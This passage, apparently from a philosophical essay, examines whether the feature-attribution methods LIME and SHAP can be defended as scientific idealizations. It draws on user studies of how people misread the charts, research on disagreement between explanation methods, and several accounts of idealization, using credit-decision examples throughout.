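This is a problem for the claim that LIME and SHAP flag irrelevant features, because a false value can flag irrelevance only to readers who can recognize it as false. Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where the idealizations are. But explanations of machine-learning models often go to people who know little about how such models work.

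Suppose LIME gives loan size a score of zero because no small change in the amount would have altered the decision, although halving it would have. A statistician who knows how LIME samples can read the zero as "unimportant for small changes near this case". The applicant may read it as "the size of my loan didn't matter" and never ask for a smaller one.

A defender can reply that the method is sound and only its presentation failed. We wouldn't blame the ideal gas law if a child concluded from it that molecules pass through one another. Sullivan's framework allows for this reply, since its last phase is an evaluation of what the user sees, separate from the rules the method has to satisfy. An explanation can satisfy those rules and still fail in the last phase, for instance if a bank picks from many possible explanations the one its customers will find most agreeable.

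The reply is right about the minimalist standard itself. A chart meets that standard if it keeps the difference-makers and distorts only the rest, whoever reads it. But Fleisher also offers flagging as evidence that LIME's falsehoods are idealizations, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well readers understand the explanation, which researchers can test.

### How well people read the charts

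In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who ought to be good readers. They first watched 11 employees of a technology company explore income data with either SHAP or a GAM, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The data had six built-in problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made 38 look like an unusually lucrative age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

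Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and asked what the score axis represented in a chart explaining one prediction. Only 5.6% described it accurately, and another 16.4% were partly right. The axis title was simply repeated by 23.4%, and 54.6% did not understand the axis, although everyone had access to a tutorial. These figures combine users of both tools, but the SHAP users made more mistakes reading their charts.

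About half of the respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the real charts, though they had less confidence in the underlying model. Someone who can't tell what a bar measures is unlikely to recognize a missing bar as a deliberate falsehood.

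*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) explained only logistic regressions and decision trees, whose workings people can inspect, to rule out the possibility that readers were misled by inaccurate charts. Each of 200 participants saw four kinds of faithful explanation of one such model and answered questions about information each explanation contained and information it left out. Charts of feature importance were among the easiest to understand, but people were also especially likely to read too much into them. Those who did so were more confident than those who noticed the limits.

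A reader can find a chart useful without fully understanding it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts think European data-protection law requires of explanations. One participant called a SHAP plot for a single decision "too difficult for me", and two thought such plots could mislead. The plots still seemed partly suitable for customers who want to contest a decision, because they show where to inquire further.

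It also doesn't prove much if readers find an explanation convincing. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose driving routes, then had software recommend different ones with essentially meaningless explanations. Forty-four people changed their choice at least once. The two most persuasive styles of explanation persuaded people more than 43% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a plain table of routes with a misleading recommendation and no explanation. The study did not involve LIME or SHAP, but it is a reason not to judge explanations by reader satisfaction.

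### Reading a score as advice

The most direct evidence about applicants comes from *Explanation Navigator*, in which Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Participants saw a SHAP chart for an applicant who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a low score. They could generally tell which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score.

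But four of the nine also thought the sign of a feature's contribution showed how the score would change if the feature increased, and three used the signs to decide what the applicant should change. One said of three features with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

That inference can lead applicants to make their scores worse. An applicant whose score suffers because they have too many credit cards might take the minus sign to mean that the number of cards is too low, and open another.

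Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky* because readers need the hidden details of how the scores came about to know which conclusions are safe. Adding more information did not reliably help. When a dashboard also showed how changing each feature would affect the score, participants tended to pick one chart they liked and use it for everything. A chatbot that answered questions with a suitable chart had the same weakness, because it never explained what was wrong with the reader's first conclusion.

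### Telling readers about the limits

Xuan and colleagues therefore tested a chatbot that did explain this. Of the 316 people in their online trial, 158 saw SHAP charts, and the rest saw another kind of explanation. One group got the chart and a brief note on what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the chart couldn't answer their question and why. For a third group, the chatbot then supplied an explanation that could answer it.

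Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, this time without the chatbot. The chart gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What readers of SHAP charts received | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
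| Chart and chatbot that states limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chart and chatbot that states limits and supplies another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Clearly stating the limits helped. People also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Some of the gain may come from extra attention, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten minutes for the others.

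A bank may not get the same result from a paragraph at the bottom of a refusal letter. The chatbot stated a limit just when a reader was about to overstep it, whereas the first group had a written note and still missed more than 70% of the limits. Banks may also hesitate to disclose limits, because people who learned about them but got no other explanation rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than the first group did.

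The trial included no question about what a score of zero means, so it tests flagging only indirectly. Still, it suggests that ordinary readers lack the background knowledge that flagging requires, but can learn much of it in 15 minutes.

### Explaining a decision and giving advice

In the trial, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from their chart. Among people who saw SHAP charts, the most common such question was what the applicant should change. That is a reasonable question, but answering it requires a different kind of explanation.

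If the applicant wants to understand the refusal, the explanation has to be right about the bank's model, which is the model-model question. If they want a different decision next time, it also has to be right about what happens when a person changes something in their life, which Sullivan treats as a model-world question. Sullivan points out that a distortion can be harmless for one purpose and serious for the other.

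Suppose a bank's model adds 0.4 to an applicant's risk for high debt and 0.3 for low savings, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is 0.3 or more. An applicant with high debt and good savings has a risk of 0.4, so the bank refuses the loan. If we change only the debt entry to low, the risk drops to zero. Debt therefore made the difference, and an explanation that treats debt and savings as independent is correct about the model. But if the applicant uses their savings to pay off the debt, their savings will be low, their risk will be 0.3, and the bank will refuse them again.

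Good advice therefore requires a causal model of how debt, savings and the other features affect one another in the applicant's life. Sullivan notes that such models are hard to obtain and that most research on this kind of advice doesn't aim for one. Conditional Shapley values can't replace a causal model, because they reflect which features are associated in the data, not what would happen if someone changed one of them.

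Purpose also affects what an explanation may leave out. Sullivan's example is a decision driven mainly by a feature that the applicant can't change, such as race or gender. A bank might lend to men who earn at least 30,000 and to women who earn at least 40,000. It would then refuse a woman who earns 35,000. An explanation meant as advice could correctly tell her to earn 5,000 more, and it would leave out her gender because she can't act on it. Yet her gender made the difference, since a man with the same income would have got the loan.

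The statement about income may leave gender out if it is offered as advice, but as an explanation it fails the minimalist standard because it omits a difference-maker. The omission also hides her best ground for complaint. Sullivan accepts it only if the bank makes clear that it is offering advice and not explaining its decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bank could abuse such advice by telling an applicant to raise their income and stay longer in a job while deliberately withholding that a change of gender would have been enough.

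Sullivan makes this point about *counterfactual* explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision. LIME and SHAP can score gender like any other feature, but the same problem arises if a bank limits the chart to features its customers can change. A single explanation could both explain a refusal and advise the customer, but Sullivan doubts that it often will when the most important feature can't be changed. Two separate statements, headed "why we refused" and "what you could do", would be safer.

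### From the model to the world

Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions, "why did the system deny me credit?" and "why am I not credit-worthy?" The second is about the applicant rather than the software. They report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart.

This confusion also appears in published research. Sarpong and Commey list claims, taken from applied papers, that attribution scores support only with strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature with a higher score matters more to the phenomenon itself. Another is that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the amount of its score. The second claim usually fails even for a linear model, because the SHAP score depends on both the feature's weight and how far the applicant's value is from the average.

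*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such claims are in business research. Of the 181 papers it reviewed, all of which made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about relationships in the data. One paper, for example, used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and then recommended actions to managers. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, so it was a little over half among the rest.

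To test whether the inference works, they then simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 records each, varying the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and how many curved effects and interactions there were. Because they had written the rules that generated the outcomes, they knew the right answers. For each data set, they trained the most accurate model they could find and checked whether SHAP and LIME got the direction of each main feature's effect right and ranked the features correctly.

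Both methods did well on average but much worse on some data sets, and a researcher with real data would have no obvious way to know which kind they had. In the worst cases, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true one.

More accurate models led to better explanations, but accuracy alone did not ensure good ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the *Rashomon effect*, in which many equally accurate models rely on different features. For each data set, they compared ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one data set, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of twenty in another. Correlated features made this worse, because a model can use one in place of another.

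This suggests training several good models and checking whether their explanations agree. In the simulations, agreement was a good sign that the ranking was right, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. It was a much weaker sign that the direction was right, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. Agreement would therefore give little reassurance to a manager who wants to know whether a higher price helps or hurts sales.

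The simulations also favored the methods. Wang and colleagues got the "true" ranking by applying SHAP or LIME to the rules that generated the data. This tests whether the trained model is a good substitute for those rules, but not whether the scores measure importance properly, so a method whose scores don't distinguish AND from OR could still match the "true" ranking perfectly.

### Why better models and better explanations are not enough

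Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the problem would remain however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. We check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check covers how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

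The first example is a set of neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, along with other irrelevant parts of the image. These explanations were faithful, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks had learned to recognize the source. Their performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

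Testing at other hospitals exposed that mistake, but it can't expose every mistake of this kind. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital. A network that detects posture and a network that detects disease would then make the same predictions for every available patient, so testing at more hospitals couldn't tell them apart. Testing a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but someone would have to suspect posture first and then arrange that case.

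Oh and Jin last consider a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input. They argue that even this model might reach its answers by a different mechanism, so a faithful explanation of it could still be wrong about the world.

This last case threatens LIME and SHAP less than it threatens methods that describe a network's internal workings. LIME and SHAP scores concern only how outputs depend on inputs, and a model that gave the right answer even for deliberately altered cases would have that dependence right. But ordinary records don't include the altered cases, so nobody can use them to establish that a model gets those cases right, and in practice researchers are in the same position as the hospital that can't tell posture from disease.

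Scores can still be used to suggest hypotheses. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can describe how a phenomenon *might* work if it fits prior theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can be tested. Wang and colleagues also recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with a method designed for causal questions. Another study used SHAP to work out which production settings affected quality in a semiconductor factory, then tested the results there.

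## Other kinds of idealization these methods might be

An explanation that fails the minimalist standard may still succeed as another kind of idealization. Sullivan makes this point about LIME and SHAP, and adds that any other kind needs its own justification and tests. One of several candidates is Potochnik's causal patterns, discussed earlier, which allow an explanation to omit a difference-maker that doesn't matter for the user's purpose.

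### Using several partial models

Chemists have two standard ways to model a molecule. Valence-bond models assign each pair of bonding electrons to two neighboring atoms, while molecular-orbital models spread the electrons over the whole molecule. The assumptions conflict, but chemists use both. Weisberg calls this practice multiple-models idealization. As Sullivan summarizes the case for it, no single model can be as accurate and as general as scientists would like, so they divide these goals among several. Comparing the models can also help show what is relevant, because a shared result is less likely to come from the peculiarities of any one model.

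Sullivan suggests combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations in this way. Each method could then meet a less demanding standard, because none would have to capture the whole decision alone.

Two rules show how this could work for our applicant, who has high debt and low income. The AND rule refuses only applicants with both, while the OR rule refuses anyone with at least one.

| Feature | SHAP | LIME, narrow neighbourhood | What the two scores suggest together |
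|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, AND rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | It matters, and fixing it alone would reverse the refusal |
| High debt, OR rule | 0.5 | 0.1 | It matters, but fixing it alone would not be enough |
| Postcode, either rule | 0 | 0 | It doesn't matter |

SHAP gives the first two rows the same score, and LIME gives the last two nearly the same score. Someone who reads both scores can tell all three rows apart.

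Analysts have to read the two methods' results in the right way, however. If an analyst averages them, high debt gets 0.7 under AND and 0.3 under OR. But if another bank's model adds 0.3 to a risk score for high debt, both methods give debt 0.3, and so does the average. The analyst then can't tell a feature that is sufficient for refusal from one that makes a modest separate contribution. This illustrates the first of two difficulties Sullivan raises, which is that nobody has a rule for weighing the models when they conflict.

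### How often the methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

All but one of the interviewees said that scores from different methods aren't comparable, since LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of an output. But the interviewees expected the methods to agree on which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One described a bankruptcy counting toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement".

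Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* also requires each shared feature to have the same position, *sign agreement* requires the same direction, and *signed rank agreement* requires both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one with a rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs they put in the same order. For example, if LIME's top three features are debt, income and past default, and SHAP's are income, debt and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is zero.

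They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using COMPAS records for 4,937 defendants, the German credit data, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features high on one list tended to be low on the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven, and stronger still on the news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.

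These figures need to be compared with what chance would produce. In the main COMPAS comparison, k was five out of seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. For the news articles, k was 11, a quarter of the average length of 44 words. Two random orderings of 44 words would have an average rank agreement of about 0.02, so a value just under 0.1 is low but better than chance.

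LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Both methods scored the same predefined image regions, and a photograph usually has few of these, which makes agreement easier. When the gradient methods scored individual pixels, one pair had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient, in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how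 recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation fitted their intuition. Almost a quarter said LIME or SHAP was better for data in tables.

None of these reasons shows that an explanation is right about the model.

Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% for people who used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do is therefore 12 of these 14 people.

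### When a conflict is harmless

Fleisher conceded in 2022 that disagreement between methods was a reason to doubt many of their current uses, and left the problem for later work. The Central New York Humanities Corridor's 2023 talk announcement, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, reports his view that treating the methods as idealized models can "partially alleviate" the problem. Fleisher's CV lists talks on the subject up to 2025 but no published paper, so his argument has to be pieced together. One clue is the claim in the conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* that different idealizations suit different models and audiences, and that this should guide the choice of method. If so, two explanations can appear to conflict because they serve different purposes, as the chemists' models do.

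This works when the methods answer different questions. The earlier bank's risk score rises with debt up to 10,000 and then falls. For an applicant who owes 20,000, with a debt-free customer as the baseline, SHAP gives debt a score of +0.4. If LIME samples only debts close to 20,000, its coefficient for debt is negative. Both signs are correct, although they look just like the interviewee's clear disagreement about bankruptcy. The applicant's risk score is higher than the debt-free customer's, and a little more debt would lower it.

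Some of the results from Krishna and colleagues fit this account. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The earlier model 2*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, shows why, because *a* has the larger gradient but *b* supplies more of the total.

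The difference between SHAP's baseline and LIME's neighbourhood matters in the same way. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study said their choice of method would depend on whether they wanted a comparison with "some baseline individual state" or an account of the model's immediate local behaviour.

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for deciding whether a conflict is real. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat a feature as absent. The analyst then estimates the sampling error by running each method with more samples, and should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the scores to settle, but they compared methods that calculate different quantities. Their disagreement rates measure how often practitioners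 face conflicting charts, not how often a method is wrong.

A conflict is harmful when the user has one question and both charts are presented as answers to it. If a bank sends LIME and SHAP charts under the heading "main reasons for your refusal", the applicant can't reconcile them by noting that LIME reports a slope and SHAP a share. The same is true when two LIME charts differ only because the analyst chose different kernel widths and had no reason to prefer either. Although the widths technically define different questions, nobody asked those questions.

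The defense also raises a problem for anyone who thinks LIME and SHAP are both minimalist idealizations. On that view, both should identify the features that made the difference to a given decision. If their lists differ, at least one is usually wrong, unless the decision has several minimal sufficient sets. Under the OR rule, for example, a list with only debt and a list with only income are both correct, and the applicant is better off with both lists.

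### When agreement is reassuring

Agreement between explanations isn't always good either. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, found that two versions of SHAP and LIME gave similar patterns for several features of the German credit data, including loan size and duration. It treats such agreement as a practical sign that an explanation isn't an artifact of one technique, but not as proof that the learned relationship is correct.

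The agreement is stronger evidence if the methods have different weaknesses. Two of the three methods in that comparison calculate Shapley values, so their agreement adds little. LIME and SHAP also share a weakness, since both represent the decision as a sum. For the refusal caused by a mismatch between employment and tax records, both could give the two records a score of zero, and so agree while missing the cause of the refusal.

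Sullivan hopes that using several methods will at least make deception harder. A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the unrealistic variants that LIME and SHAP generate. In the experiments Sullivan cites, attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, but attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Adding SHAP to LIME therefore protects against a developer who targets LIME, but much less against one who targets SHAP. Counterfactual explanations would add another check, although people can manipulate some of those too.

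Sullivan's second difficulty is that readers may find several explanations confusing. The credit-card applicants who settled on one chart from a dashboard support this worry. Sullivan concludes that the multiple-models approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models. That seems right for LIME and SHAP in their current form. An engineer can learn what each score measures and query the model when the scores conflict, while an applicant with two charts has no way to choose between them.

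### Toy models

Scientists also learn from *toy models*, which are so simple that nobody expects them to match reality closely. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbors are like them. No city works this way, but the model shows that even mild preferences can segregate a population.

Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that some surrogates can play a similar role. A toy surrogate is a global surrogate that a non-expert can follow, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, with features that are meaningful to its users. Unlike Schelling's model, it represents another model rather than the world.

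On Páez's pragmatic view of representation, a toy surrogate has to let people draw conclusions about the black-box model and achieve their goals, but it doesn't have to resemble the model in its structure. User studies would then have to determine how large a decision tree can grow before it stops being a toy.

LIME and SHAP have the simplicity of toy models but lack their scope. Suppose a neural network follows the AND rule for 97% of applicants. A toy surrogate could be the rule "refuse if debt is high and income is low; otherwise approve". An applicant who reads this rule learns how the two conditions combine, which equal SHAP scores for debt and income don't show. They can then also see that scores of 1/2 and 1/2 mean both conditions were necessary. This supports Páez's claim that people need global methods to make sense of local ones.

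The toy surrogate has the opposite weakness, because it gives the wrong account of some of the other 3%, who can't tell from the rule that they are exceptions. A local method at least queries the model about cases like theirs. Páez accepts that a toy surrogate may be much less accurate than the model, since it is meant to convey only a basic idea of how the model behaves. That is a reasonable aim when a bank describes its lending in general, but a weak basis for telling one person why they didn't get a loan.

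Páez's pragmatic test does apply to local explanations. Judging by the online trial described earlier, lay readers of SHAP charts do poorly on it unless something like a chatbot explains the limits to them.

### Approximation

The philosopher John Norton distinguishes idealizations from approximations. An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. An idealization, in his sense, is a separate system, real or imaginary, with some properties that describe the target inexactly.

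A falling ball illustrates the difference. If air resistance is proportional to speed, the ball's speed after *t* seconds is

v = (g/k) · (1 − exp(−kt))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.01, the speed after two seconds is about 19.4 meters per second. The simpler formula v = gt gives 19.6, which is 1% too high. If we say that the ball's speed is roughly gt, we are approximating. If we imagine another ball falling in a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, we are idealizing.

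A linear fit can be either. For the AND rule, the narrow LIME surrogate is

−0.81 + 0.9 · debt + 0.9 · income

We can read this as a rough statement about the outputs of the bank's own model, or as a description of an imaginary second bank that actually adds up points. Fleisher has something like the second reading in mind when he says that LIME represents the original model "as if it calculated a linear equation".

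The first reading is easier to justify because it requires only that the error be small over a stated range. A bank could truthfully report that this formula is accurate to within 0.1 for anyone who differs from the applicant on at most one of the two conditions. LIME can therefore count as a good approximation, as long as someone measures the error and tells the user where it becomes large.

But this reading loses much of what Fleisher wanted. An approximation doesn't show how the model combines its features, and a small coefficient in it doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant. Under the OR rule, debt has a coefficient of 0.1 in a surrogate that fits very well near the applicant, although debt alone is enough for a refusal.

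SHAP approximates the same model poorly, because its surrogate's output is off by half the distance between approval and refusal for anyone with only one problem.

SHAP scores can be read in a way that involves no falsehood. High debt raises the output by exactly 1/2 on average, over all the orders in which we can replace the baseline customer's features with the applicant's. LIME's coefficients can also be exact summaries of its weighted samples. Read this way, the scores don't misrepresent anything, so they need no defense as idealizations. But few applicants want to know an average over orders of replacement. To get from that average to a reason for the refusal, they have to treat the sum of the scores as a description of how the bank decided, which reintroduces the falsehood.

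### Matching the observations without claiming the truth

According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, a scientific theory has to be *empirically adequate*, which means that it gets the observable phenomena right, but it doesn't have to be true about things nobody can observe. Scientists who accept a theory believe that it is empirically adequate and commit to working with it.

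In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to machine learning. They propose that users of a black-box model maintain a "scientific theory" of it for as long as it is in use. The theory consists of a readable surrogate, a record of the model's observed behavior, and documentation that outsiders can check. The surrogate must agree with the model on every observation in the record, and users must revise it if a new observation contradicts it. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate reveals the model's true reasoning.

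Their example is a classifier that predicts whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, is old enough to harvest. Developers want to know where the classifier fails, farm workers ask why it rejected a particular batch, and auditors check whether it treats different populations consistently. These groups might currently use separate methods and get incompatible answers, so the proposal would have them all consult the same record. As a proof of concept, Müller and colleagues built an algorithm that maintains a set of rules as observations accumulate.

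LIME and SHAP don't meet this standard. LIME may query the model thousands of times to explain one decision, then keep a few coefficients that need not reproduce the model's outputs. In the AND example, SHAP's surrogate contradicts two of the four results used to compute its scores. A LIME surrogate does better if we count only decisions, since it gets all of them right in that example. It could serve as a small theory of those cases, but nobody is committed to revising it when the next applicant's case contradicts it.

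A table that lists every recorded input and output would also meet this standard, since it agrees with all the observations, but it explains nothing. Müller and colleagues therefore also require the surrogate to belong to an interpretable class, and ask its designers to justify practical virtues such as compactness. Whether a surrogate explains anything depends mostly on these added requirements.

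Another weakness is that Müller and colleagues require a surrogate to agree only with the available observations. Van Fraassen's own notion of adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has yet observed. For a classifier, that means its output for every possible input, so a fully adequate surrogate would pass Sullivan's MAP rule and could replace the model. The narrower requirement avoids this result, but it allows two surrogates to be equally adequate while one uses race and the other uses age and criminal history, if those features go together in every recorded case. Constructive empiricists can accept such a tie when the difference is unobservable, but here anyone with access can observe it by changing the race in a record and running the model again. An explanation of a decision should have to pass that test, and a good policy for adding observations would require it.

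Constructive empiricism helps answer one complaint against LIME and SHAP, that their surrogates compute outputs differently from the black-box model. If the theory isn't about the hidden computation, this difference is not a defect, though errors about the outputs still are.

### A new practice

Sullivan also considers whether none of the existing categories fits. Idealization in science usually ignores the details of particular cases to capture a general pattern, as the ideal gas law ignores the differences between gases. Explanation methods such as LIME do the reverse, distorting the model's general behavior to focus on one decision. Sullivan tentatively calls this a "hasty generalization" practice.

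LIME's local approximation has some precedent in physics. Physicists who study a pendulum often replace the sine of its angle with the angle itself, which makes the equation linear. At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the angle is less than 0.2% larger than its sine. At one radian it is 19% larger. This distorts the general equation to get a simple account of small swings, much as LIME replaces a complicated model with a sum near one applicant. But physicists can calculate the error at any angle before they use the formula, while LIME's users have to estimate it by querying the model, and for many decisions the error isn't negligible in any neighbourhood.

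Sullivan warns that developers can't make an explanation succeed just by saying it belongs to a new practice. They have to say what the practice is for and why its distortions serve that purpose. By analogy with the pendulum, a justification for LIME could specify a question about small changes, a range based on the applicant's circumstances, and a measured error within that range. LIME explanations could meet these conditions, but the standard procedure doesn't ensure that they do.

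That justification wouldn't apply to SHAP, which doesn't limit itself to cases close to the applicant's. Lundberg and Lee's theorem provides part of a different justification for anyone who accepts their requirements and has to give each feature a share of the output. The theorem doesn't explain why a refusal that depended on two conditions together should be divided into separate shares.
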